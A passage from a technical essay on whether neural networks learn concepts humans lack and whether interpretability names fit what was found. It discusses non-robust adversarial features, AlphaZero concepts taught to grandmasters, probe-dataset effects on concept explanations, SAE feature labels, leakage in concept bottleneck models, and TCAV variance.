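for some positive $\rho$. It is *robust* if the average stays above some positive $\gamma$ even after an adversary has made the most damaging small change $\delta$ to every input:

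$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big] \ge \gamma .$$

A feature can be useful without being robust if it adds up weak evidence from many pixels. Suppose $f$ is based on the sum of 10,000 pixel values, half of them subtracted, and each pixel varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. The sum then has a standard deviation of 20. Changing every pixel by 0.01, a twentieth of its standard deviation, can shift the sum by 100, or five standard deviations, if each change is in the right direction. With $f$ scaled to a standard deviation of 1, this could lower the average of $y\,f(x)$ from 0.5 to −4.5, so the feature would strongly indicate the wrong class.

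To test whether such features help with ordinary pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. For example, they made imperceptible changes to a picture of a dog until a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They chose the new labels either at random or by a fixed rule that replaced each class with another. Then they trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

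| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels set by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The result for the fixed rule is the most surprising, because if every dog in training is labeled "cat", a network that learns the visible shape of a dog will call ordinary dogs cats. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned something else from the altered pictures that also marks ordinary cats. With random labels, the alteration may make a picture look very slightly more like its new class, which would give the network a little visible evidence to learn from. A follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that this evidence could account for only a small part of the accuracy.

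The same idea explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. If the patterns are in the data, separate networks will tend to learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures and found that the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by the original adversarial examples.

Some adversarial examples don't work this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples that don't transfer between networks, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one set of weights. Because they are evidence of a fault in a network, they don't support the view that networks have concepts people lack.

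Later researchers have also disagreed about how alien the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) finds that some belong to larger patterns that people recognise, so they may be easier to interpret than they look in isolation. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes an experiment in which people saw nonsense images that networks had confidently labelled, and guessed the labels at rates well above chance.

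Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on these patterns, an explanation can't be both faithful to the model and meaningful to people. This goes further than their evidence, because a pattern that a tiny change can destroy isn't necessarily incomprehensible. Everyone understands odd and even numbers, for example, even though adding one turns an odd number into an even one. Freiesleben gives the example of a texture typical of sweaters. It predicts sweaters well and people could learn to look for it, but they seldom use it, probably because other cues are better and easier to see from a distance. The training-set experiment shows that networks can classify pictures by patterns that people don't use, but it didn't test whether people could learn them.

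### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* did include such a test in chess. Earlier research had found human concepts in AlphaZero, and this study looked for concepts missing from human play. It defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful for a task, contains no irrelevant detail, and can be passed from one agent to another.

The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since such positions were likely to be difficult. In each position, AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play and rejected others. The researchers looked for a vector with few non-zero entries whose dot product with the network's activations was higher along the chosen line than along the rejected ones. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the comparison. Such a vector might represent the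 reason for the plan, or it might fit only that position.

They then tested whether each candidate could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that picked the same move as the later version less than 20% of the time. They trained the earlier version on positions that exemplified the concept and tested it on new ones. It learned faster than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

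A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network, then extracted the main directions in which the activations varied for each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions reproduced its vector more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, however many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 passed both filters. The novelty filter compares only games, and a grandmaster may well know an idea that rarely arises in play.

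The four participants were the grandmasters Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in puzzles that exemplified three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

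| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching | Puzzles in each phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

All four players improved, but the numbers are small. Together, the percentages amount to 13 correct answers out of 52 before teaching and 24 out of 52 afterwards, and the fourth player solved only one more puzzle. The human study also had no equivalent of the pupil network's training on random positions, so some of the improvement could have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style, or from easier puzzles in the last phase. But the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

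In a puzzle for one of the successful concepts, the grandmaster developed White's bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop further forward, so that Black pushes a pawn to drive it away, and only then retreats it to the natural square. The pawn move leaves Black's king more exposed, which in one continuation makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Human players also provoke weakening pawn moves, but the plan connecting this small provocation to a queen sacrifice was new. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of the four puzzles for this concept before teaching and in two out of four afterwards.

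This is some evidence that AlphaZero had chess knowledge these players lacked. However, much of that knowledge seems to consist of familiar ideas that AlphaZero combines in unfamiliar ways or ranks differently, for example by valuing space over material. The term "new concept" may therefore suggest something stranger than the study found.

### Stand-ins, natural kinds and artefacts

A network may track something that people don't without having a *concept* of it. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, sets a fairly modest standard, which some animals meet. A concept has to be reasonably stable, open to revision, usable when the thing itself is absent, and able to combine with other concepts. Boge's examples include Alex, a parrot that could say whether two objects had the same colour or shape, even if it had never seen them before. To have a concept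 of one colour, an animal needs a contrasting colour and properties of another kind, such as shapes, that it can combine with either colour.

Boge argues that networks have *functional concept proxies* instead, which would make the term "machine concept" an overstatement. These proxies are parts of a network that give it abilities like those that concepts give people, or better ones, but that fail in some circumstances in ways that show they are not concepts. For example, a direction for stripes might help a classifier recognise zebras just as the concept *striped* would, but not help it compare a striped shirt with a spotted one.

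A network that has only proxies for concepts can still put people at a disadvantage. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the body language of the people around it, and researchers use its name for networks that succeed through unreliable cues. Boge describes the opposite case, the *Actually Smart Hans Problem*, in which a network succeeds by using properties that generalise well but for which no person has a concept. Because the network has only proxies, it probably couldn't explain these properties either, and scientists would be able to predict more than they understand. AlphaFold's success with proteins raises the same worry.

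Buckner asks whether science should rely on such properties, and starts from a puzzle about induction. The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined *grue* as green before some future time and blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so it's hard to say why the evidence supports "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue". W. V. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that had helped their ancestors predict successfully. But this doesn't show that those are the only similarities worth using. If a network finds others that predict better, a pragmatist like Quine should be willing to adopt them.

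A pattern that predicts accurately may still be an *artefact*, something that the method of observation adds. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light source, but it isn't part of the scene. Some of the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found could similarly come from the way networks process images, or they could be real properties that people can't perceive. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to most people, and those contrasts may affect their choice of mate.

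Buckner suggests several ways to tell the two apart. Researchers can trace patterns to the design choices that produce them, as they did with the checkerboard textures that once spoiled computer-generated images. They can check whether networks of very different designs find the same pattern. They can also test whether altering the pattern has the predicted effect. If altering a pattern in a protein changes how it folds in the predicted way, the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact. Adversarial examples already transfer between networks, which is some evidence of the second kind, but the networks may share the design choices that produce the patterns.

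### Comparing sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure how far a particular machine concept is from a human one, which these arguments don't provide. It treats every concept as a set of inputs. *Begins with b* is the set $C$ of all tokens that begin with that letter. An entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary defines another set $N$, the tokens that activate it. The mismatch is the share of all tokens that are in only one of the two sets. If 100 tokens out of 10,000 begin with *b*, and the entry responds to 90 of them and 40 others, then 50 tokens are in only one set, and the mismatch is 0.5%.

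The researchers applied this idea to 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, using 168,964 tokens. For each letter, they took the most selective entry that responded to at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The set of tokens the entry responded to roughly matched the set beginning with the letter in only 5% of cases. For *b*, the entry also responded to "getBean" and "listBox". The model seems to represent something like "the letter near the start", but the researchers found no description that fitted exactly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their best rule for *b* scored 0.93 on held-out tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

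This method can reveal where a plausible label doesn't quite fit a neuron. It also treats a neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as having one concept for which people have no word, instead of two human concepts mixed together. But if any set of inputs counts as a concept, every neuron has one, however arbitrary the set. A set of inputs also can't distinguish properties that always occur together in the data.

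People may be able to grasp a machine concept even when it doesn't match one they already have. "The letter near the start" is an unusual property, but five words are enough to describe it. Zhang and colleagues also looked at the tokens that activated two entries at once. One entry responded to forms of "add" and the other to verbs for sorting, and the tokens that activated both included "add", "insert" and "delete". They count this as a new concept, but programmers would recognise it as a list of editing operations.

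### Whether a teachable concept was ever beyond people

Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it. By that standard, human concepts change over time, and *smartphone* wasn't one a hundred years ago. An AlphaZero concept that no chess player used in 2017 could become a human concept as soon as a grandmaster learned it. The claim that people lack a concept therefore applies to a particular time and doesn't imply that they could never understand it.

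The chess study claims no more than this, since its abstract describes the knowledge as possibly beyond what people know but not beyond what they can grasp. Its method also made that result more likely, because it kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn from examples. The 97.6% that failed may have included some that no person could learn, along with many that were useless. The study also defines concepts as knowledge that agents can pass on, so anything AlphaZero could never teach to another agent wouldn't count as a concept.

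Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim similarly concede that it may be possible to describe any machine concept in ordinary language, if the description can be long enough. They object that long descriptions are impractical, as conversation would be if nobody had a word for "house". This is a good reason to invent words, but it is a much weaker claim than their title suggests. They also argue that the gap will widen as machines surpass people at more tasks, which is plausible but doesn't show that people will be unable to learn from the machines.

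How many of these properties are beyond people therefore depends on what "human-interpretable" means. If a person has to recognise the property without training, AlphaZero's concepts don't qualify, and neither do many of a radiologist's. If people can learn to recognise it, some of AlphaZero's concepts qualify. If they can also use instruments, the birds' plumage qualifies, because a suitable camera can record it, and so do the responses to which Gemini assigns high probability, because a computer can identify them. Nobody has shown that people can learn to see the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues studied, but a computer can measure them.

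The most generous version of the interpretability claim, that someone could eventually learn the property, is almost impossible to refute, because a failure to learn it may only mean that the person needs more teaching. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for a concept before being taught the concept but missed it in a puzzle afterwards, and the researchers suggest that the concept may need more examples. A claim about interpretability is easier to test if it specifies who must learn the property, how much teaching they get, and what they must then be able to do.

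Choosing the right move also requires less than understanding why it works. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* argues that, on any of the main theories of explanation, it is hard for networks to give people an understanding of *why* something happens. Chess may be an unusually favourable case, because AlphaZero's search supplies the continuations that justify a move. After seeing them, the grandmaster who had developed the bishop at once could explain that the detour provokes a pawn move and gives White a target to attack.

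## Whether the name given to a concept fits what was found

A name such as *striped* is meant to hold for every picture a network might receive, but the evidence for it comes from a limited set. Suppose an analyst computes a CAV from 50 striped photographs and 50 random ones. Of the striped photographs, 45 show zebras, tigers and other animals, and five show shirts or wallpaper. Only five of the random photographs show animals. A classifier that responds to animals and ignores stripes would then classify 45 of the 50 photographs in each set correctly, for an accuracy of 90%. It would do about as well on held-out photographs from the same collection, so the analyst would have no reason to doubt the name *striped*.

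The result depends on which new pictures the analyst tries:

| New picture | If the direction tracks *striped* | If it tracks *animal* | If it tracks *striped animal* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | yes | yes | yes |
| Striped shirt | yes | no | no |
| Brown horse | no | yes | no |
| Plain chair | no | no | no |

The shirt and the horse together separate the three properties. Another thousand zebras and chairs wouldn't.

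Even perfect accuracy doesn't show that the name fits. Ten further pictures can be sorted into yes and no in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways, and each way matches a different property that fits the original examples equally well. Most of these properties are as artificial as *grue*, and a linear classifier can't express many of them. But training selects whichever direction best separates the two sets of examples in that layer, whether or not people have a word for it.

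### One classifier and two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much names depend on the probe dataset, the labelled pictures used to locate concepts, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used three methods to explain one network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They applied each method with two probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 pictures) and Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both belong to the Broden collection and have labels for objects and their parts. The network stayed the same, so the differences between explanations from the same method came from the pictures and their labels.

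The simplest method predicts the network's answer from a weighted sum of the concepts labelled in each picture. These were the concepts with the largest weights for four of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
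| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The Pascal explanation probably looks odd because Pascal contains little related to ice rinks, so the method chose the best match available. Someone who saw only that explanation might instead conclude that the network had learned something bizarre about hockey. The two datasets also contain different kinds of pictures. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's, and Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible.

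The second method, NetDissect, names single neurons. It compares the part of each picture where a neuron is highly active with the parts labelled as a given concept, and divides the area they share by the total area they cover. The neuron gets the name of the highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. With both datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, 123 neurons got a name. According to the paper's main text, 60 of them got very different names from the two datasets, but the appendix lists 69. Neuron 239 was named *pool table* with ADE20k and *horse* with Pascal, and neuron 257 was named *tent* with one and *bus* with the other. Some of the listed pairs are closer, such as *car* and *bus*, so the count depends on how different two names have to be.

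A neuron that responds to both horses and pool tables would explain such a pair. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked for this and found that only seven of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 for both names. The check can miss such neurons, because a dataset with hardly any pool tables will give *pool table* a score near zero whatever the neuron does. The low threshold is a more basic problem, because a name can pass it without describing the neuron well. *Pool table* was the best name on the list for neuron 239, but its score was only 0.069, which means that the neuron's activity and the pool tables overlapped in about 7% of the area they covered together.

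For the third method, TCAV, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one per dataset, and measured the cosine similarity between them. The median was 0.078 and the mean 0.087 (the paper's text gives 0.078 as the average). A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees, so the two directions for a concept were almost perpendicular. The most similar pair, for *ceiling*, had a cosine of 0.267. Yet the CAVs recognised their concepts well. On average, a picture with the concept outscored one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

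Perpendicular directions can sort pictures in the same way if the activations they measure rise and fall together. If two activations are nearly equal in every available picture, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rank the pictures almost identically, and the concept's name fits both equally well. But if the gradient of a class's logit is (3, −1), the conceptual sensitivity is 3 along the first direction and −1 along the second. Low similarity between the two CAVs therefore doesn't prove that they detect different things, but it does mean that they could lead to opposite conclusions about whether the concept matters. The study compared directions, not TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

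Someone can also change the examples deliberately. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, subtly altered the example pictures without changing the network. Afterwards, corgis seemed important to a classifier's recognition of honeycombs, and stripes no longer seemed important to its recognition of zebras. The altered examples also distorted the results of a second method that relies on a linear classifier. People would still have called the pictures corgis, so looking through the examples isn't enough to confirm that the name fits the resulting direction.

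### Concepts that networks and people find hard

An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of *toilet* and *shower* suggests that the network recognises these objects and infers the room from them. That inference would be odd if the network found toilets harder to recognise than bathrooms. To compare how hard they are to recognise, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to read concepts from the features of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by normalised average precision, which is high when pictures with the concept rank above the rest and which adjusts for how common the concept is.

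The median score was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scenes they are used to explain. The gap was wider in CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled with attributes such as wing colour, where the medians were 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. For each of ten scenes, the researchers also examined the five most important concepts in another method's explanations. At least one of the five was always harder to learn than the scene itself. *Bathroom* scored 43.3%, while its five concepts ranged from 9.6% for *screen door* to 39.9% for *toilet*.

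These results cast doubt on the explanations but don't refute them. A network could combine several unreliable signs of a toilet, a bath and a shower to identify the room reliably. The classifiers also use only the network's second-to-last layer, and in AlphaZero's network some concepts were easier to detect in earlier layers. Still, if a direction detects screen doors poorly, there are only weak grounds for calling it *screen door*, and an explanation that relies on it needs other evidence.

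People also have to recognise the concepts. Kim and colleagues tested people only on saliency maps, but Ramaswamy and colleagues tested concept-based explanations on 125 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers in the concept groups ticked the concepts present in photographs and saw the scores for four possible scenes update as they ticked. They then guessed which scene the network had predicted. Another group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead.

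| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Accuracy in predicting the network | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

For the concept groups, accuracy was calculated from the concepts workers ticked, not from the workers' guesses. The researchers took the scene with the highest score as the prediction. They used only photographs for which the correct concepts led to the correct scene, so someone who recognised every concept correctly would have scored 100%. The shortfall of 35 percentage points therefore reflects disagreement between the workers and the dataset's labels about what was in the pictures. The group given eight concepts scored 4.8 points higher than the group given example pictures, but this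 difference could easily be chance, since each group had 25 people and the standard deviations were 24 and 30 points.

The researchers offered workers explanations with 4 to 64 concepts and showed that longer ones matched the network more often. 82% of the workers preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The paper calls 32 an upper bound, but recognition had already dropped noticeably between 8 and 16, so 32 doesn't seem to be a distinct threshold. The workers knew little about machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

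### Sparse autoencoder features and human labels

Features found by a sparse autoencoder are named afterwards, but the names still have to fit. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared features from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, with people's labels for pictures. The labels covered the 312 attributes in CUB and 80 kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

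For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the labels. If $P$ is the share of pictures activating the feature that have the attribute, and $R$ is the share of pictures with the attribute that activate the feature, the match is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Matches improved when up to three features could represent an attribute together, with the attribute counted as detected if any of the three was active. This works when an SAE has split *striped* into narrow and broad stripes. It works less well for one of the paper's own examples, in which *striped belly* splits into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, because a plain belly would then count as striped.

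A feature can match an attribute well because it responds to something that accompanies the attribute. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures meant to differ in only one respect. In one pair, a bird's breast changed from plain to spotted while the pose and background stayed the same. In others, an umbrella or a car disappeared from a street. After checks, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. If the names fit, the features matched to *spotted* should switch on in the edited picture and those matched to *plain* should switch off. The score for the bird pairs is the average change in the first group minus the average change in the second, so it is 2 if every feature responds correctly and about 0 if none responds to the edit.

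Random and untrained SAEs scored close to zero, while trained ones did clearly better, so some names captured the property that changed. But a better match with the labels didn't always mean a better response to the edits. For one common type of SAE, the match with the bird labels kept improving as the dictionary grew to 2,048 entries, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across the SAEs for everyday scenes, the correlation between the two measures was near zero or negative, depending on the matching method. A larger dictionary offers more candidates for each attribute, which makes accidental matches more likely, and even an untrained SAE matches the labels better as it grows.

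A low match between a feature and a concept can reflect bad labels as well as a bad name. The four pictures that most activated a feature matched to *sports ball* were all related to tennis, and one had no visible ball. Features matched to *orange upperparts* responded to orange birds, but in three of the top four pictures the orange was on the underside. The top pictures for *striped breast* did show striped breasts, but one had clearly been mislabelled.

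The edits also affected features that should have stayed the same. In the bird pairs, features matched to an unchanged attribute switched on or off about 21% of the time, compared with 12% in the scenes. Klotz and colleagues consider this low, but for a bird with dozens of attributes, it means that many names would appear to change after a single edit. Imperfect editing may be part of the cause.

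### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A *concept bottleneck model* seems to avoid the naming problem, because its designers choose the names before training. One layer contains a unit for each concept, such as *black wings*, and the designers use labels from people to train each unit to predict its concept. The later layers predict the class from these units. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and correct a unit's value if it is wrong.

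Such a unit can predict its concept accurately and still carry other information, which researchers call *leakage*. Suppose a unit for *striped* outputs 0.99 for zebras and 0.90 for tigers. A user who rounds these numbers sees "striped" both times, but the rest of the network can use a threshold of 0.95 to tell the two animals apart. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation *sufficient* if it keeps all the information about its concept and *minimal* if it contains no other information. This unit is sufficient but not minimal, and measuring its accuracy tests only whether it is sufficient.

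In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with a unit for only one of ten medical concepts. With the true values of the tenth concept, the average error in the grade was 0.80. When they trained the unit first and the rest of the network afterwards, the error was 0.75. When they trained both together, it fell to 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 for a model with all ten units. The unit trained together with the network must have carried a good deal of information about the grade that its concept didn't contain.

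Separate training doesn't always prevent leakage, though. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two units, *is 4* and *is 5*. The data contained no fours or fives, so the correct output for both units was always "no" and the concepts were useless for the task. The network should have been right 50% of the time, but it reached 69%. The units' outputs still varied with how closely each digit resembled a four or a five, which helped separate odd from even.

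Rounding each output to 0 or 1 removes this route. But Mahinpei and colleagues also found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together capture more about the data than expected. Adding spare units for missing concepts didn't keep the named units from encoding information beyond their own concepts either.

The bird photographs show how a unit can match its label without using the relevant part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues drew saliency maps for individual units and found that the *wing pattern* unit depended on the whole bird and that the map for *leg color* missed the leg. In their data, every training picture of a species had the same concept labels, so any cue that identified the species would also predict its leg colour. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) similarly found that a model could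 predict bill length without relying on the bill, and that the maps for *striped breast*, *brown upperparts* and bill length looked alike. Saliency maps have weaknesses, but a more direct test supports these findings. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an experiment in which models still predicted certain concepts after researchers had covered the relevant part of the picture.

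Models that use CAVs as their concept units have a similar problem. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, tested one on CUB and found that the concept it ranked as most important was present in only 49% of the test pictures, or 55% of those it classified correctly. For an American redstart, which has a black throat, the top concept was *white throat*, and *black throat* came fourth. Some of these concepts may have ranked highly because they were absent, since a negative concept value multiplied by a negative weight raises a class's score. The model also located concepts poorly. The most active twelfth of the picture contained the centre of the relevant body part in 13% of cases, compared with about 8% for a random twelfth.

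### Measuring leakage, and a defence of it

Researchers now measure leakage by comparing a unit with the true value of its concept. *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses the score

$$\frac{\max\{0,\; I(u;y) - I(t;y)\}}{H(y)},$$

where $u$ is the unit's output, $t$ the true value of its concept and $y$ the class. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the class, and $I$ is the amount by which knowing $u$ or $t$ reduces it. A score above zero means that the unit tells us more about the class than its concept could.

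A score of zero doesn't show that the name fits. If *animal* and *striped* were equally informative about the class, a unit named *striped* that tracked *animal* would have no excess information. The score also doesn't measure whether the model uses its concepts at all. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a bottleneck model called ECBM scored better than an ordinary one (0.002 against 0.052) because it predicts the class from the image and not from the concepts.

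In a test that is easier to interpret, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training pictures, so that a picture of a sparrow might get a pelican's labels, and then retrains each model. The labels no longer match the pictures, so a model that depends on the named concepts should fail. The accuracy of models restricted to yes-or-no concepts fell to near chance. One model with continuous concept values stayed almost as accurate as before, so its accuracy was little evidence that its concepts matched their names.

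Espinosa Zarlenga (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If a model has to recognise reptiles and nobody has labelled *scales*, it can be accurate only if information about scales gets through some other way. Espinosa Zarlenga shows that a suitably trained model can leak and still improve when a user corrects its concepts. This is a good defence of using such models for prediction. But if a unit called *fur* carries the information about scales, its name still misleads users.

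### Better probe datasets and better names

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes they explain, and keeping the number of concepts below 32. To check the resemblance, they suggest retraining the network's last layer to reproduce its original answers on the probe dataset. When they did this with the scene classifier, it reproduced its original answers for 75.7% of ADE20k's pictures and 63.7% of Pascal's. If the network's own features can't reproduce its answers on those pictures, a list of concepts is unlikely to do better.

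A dataset that matches the training data should prevent explanations like the one that connected hockey with roads, but it can't separate properties that always occur together in training. If nearly every striped thing in training was an animal, the matching dataset will also contain few of the striped shirts that the analyst needs to choose between *striped* and *animal*. Using only learnable concepts removes some names that the network probably can't support, but *animal* is easy to learn, so it would remain. Shortening the list of concepts makes it easier to read but doesn't make any name on it more accurate.

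To test whether a name fits a direction, an analyst has to check whether it predicts the direction's response to pictures that weren't used to choose the name. For *striped*, the analyst should test striped objects that aren't animals, animals without stripes, and other likely explanations such as grass or strong contrast. The analyst should also change only the stripes in a picture and check that the direction responds, then change the animal or the background and check that it doesn't. People who know only the name should be able to predict which new pictures will activate the direction. No finite set of tests can rule out every alternative, so the analyst should report which kinds of picture and which rival names were tested.

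How closely a name must fit a feature depends on what the feature is used for. A feature that responds to orange anywhere on a bird is good enough for finding orange birds, but not for telling apart two species that differ in where the orange is. Changing the name often fixes a poor fit, for example from *orange upperparts* to *orange*, or from *sports ball* to *tennis*. The new name then needs to be tested on new pictures, because it was chosen to fit the old ones.

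## Whether a concept is one stable direction

Testing whether the name *striped* fits a direction assumes that there is a fixed direction to test. An analyst who repeats a TCAV analysis with different random pictures, a different classifier or a different layer gets a different vector, and sometimes the opposite conclusion. Some of these differences are estimation errors that shrink as the analyst adds pictures. Differences that persist may come from the method or the examples, in which case better ones can remove them, or from the network itself. Only differences that come from the network are evidence against the linear view, in which a layer represents a concept by shifting its activations along one direction.

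### Variation between runs

The random pictures are the simplest source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau studied what happens when the concept's pictures stay the same and the number $N$ of random pictures grows. Let $v_N$ be the CAV from $N$ random pictures, and assume that it approaches some limit $v_\infty$. They proved for logistic regression that, under mild further conditions,

$$\sqrt{N}\,(v_N - v_\infty)$$

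approaches a normal distribution, which is why the CAV's variance, added up over all its entries, falls as $1/N$. This is an ordinary estimation error, and more data cures it.

The TCAV score often fails to settle even though the CAV does. Suppose a class has 100 inputs, 60 of which have a sensitivity well above zero. The other 40 share a gradient exactly at right angles to $v_\infty$, so their true sensitivity is zero. In any one run, a small error in the CAV makes all 40 sensitivities slightly positive or all 40 slightly negative, so the score is either 1 or 0.6. More random pictures bring these sensitivities closer to zero, but they remain equally likely to be positive or negative, so the score still varies between 0.6 and 1 from run to run.

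If a sensitivity is small but not zero, its sign does settle as the number of random pictures, $N$, grows. If the error in a sensitivity has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{N}$ and the true value is 0.01, the sign is right in 54% of runs with 100 random pictures, 84% with 10,000 and practically all with a million. Wenkmann and Garreau used at most 300 random pictures per CAV in their main experiments, so inputs with small sensitivities may explain part of the variation they saw. None of this is evidence against the linear picture. A sensitivity of zero means that a small step along the direction makes no difference to the logit, and a count of positive signs can't show that.

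The variance of a TCAV score averaged over $s$ independent runs falls as $1/s$, so Wenkmann and Garreau recommend many runs with a modest number of random pictures for a stable score. For a stable CAV, they recommend one run with as many random pictures as possible, and computing it by subtracting averages instead of training a classifier.

Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting the random pictures between runs makes each CAV noisier and pulls the score towards 0.5. For an input with a true sensitivity of 0.1 and the same size of error as before, one CAV from 1,000 random pictures gives the correct sign 99.9% of the time, but a CAV from 100 pictures does so only 84% of the time. Over ten runs with 100 pictures each, the input contributes about 0.84 to the score on average, instead of nearly 1.

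Their α-TCAV computes one CAV from all the pictures and replaces the yes-or-no count with the smooth function $\Phi(\alpha S)$ of the sensitivity $S$. To choose $\alpha$, they propose estimating $\tau$, the standard deviation of each input's sensitivity over the CAVs that other samples might have produced, and setting $\alpha = 1/\tau$ for that input. A sensitivity of two standard deviations then counts as 0.98, and one of half a standard deviation as 0.69. If the errors are normal and the analyst has no prior expectation about the true sensitivity, these numbers are the probabilities that the true sensitivity is positive.

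This choice reduces the variation without removing it. For an input whose true sensitivity is zero, $\Phi(S/\tau)$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the yes-or-no count. With a fixed $\alpha$, the variance would disappear as $N$ grows, because $S$ would shrink to zero and the contribution would approach ½. But the result wouldn't be a probability, and the same $\alpha$ would have to suit every input.

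### Why a good classifier can give the wrong direction

A CAV can also converge to a direction other than the concept's. Suppose a layer has two activations, and adding the concept to a picture raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so the concept's shift is $\delta = (1, 0)$. Everything else in the pictures adds noise with variance 1 to each activation, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.9.

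The second activation contains no information about the concept, but it's a good guide to the noise in the first. If both are unusually high, the cause is probably noise. A classifier does best by subtracting most of the second activation from the first. For normally distributed noise with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier points along

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

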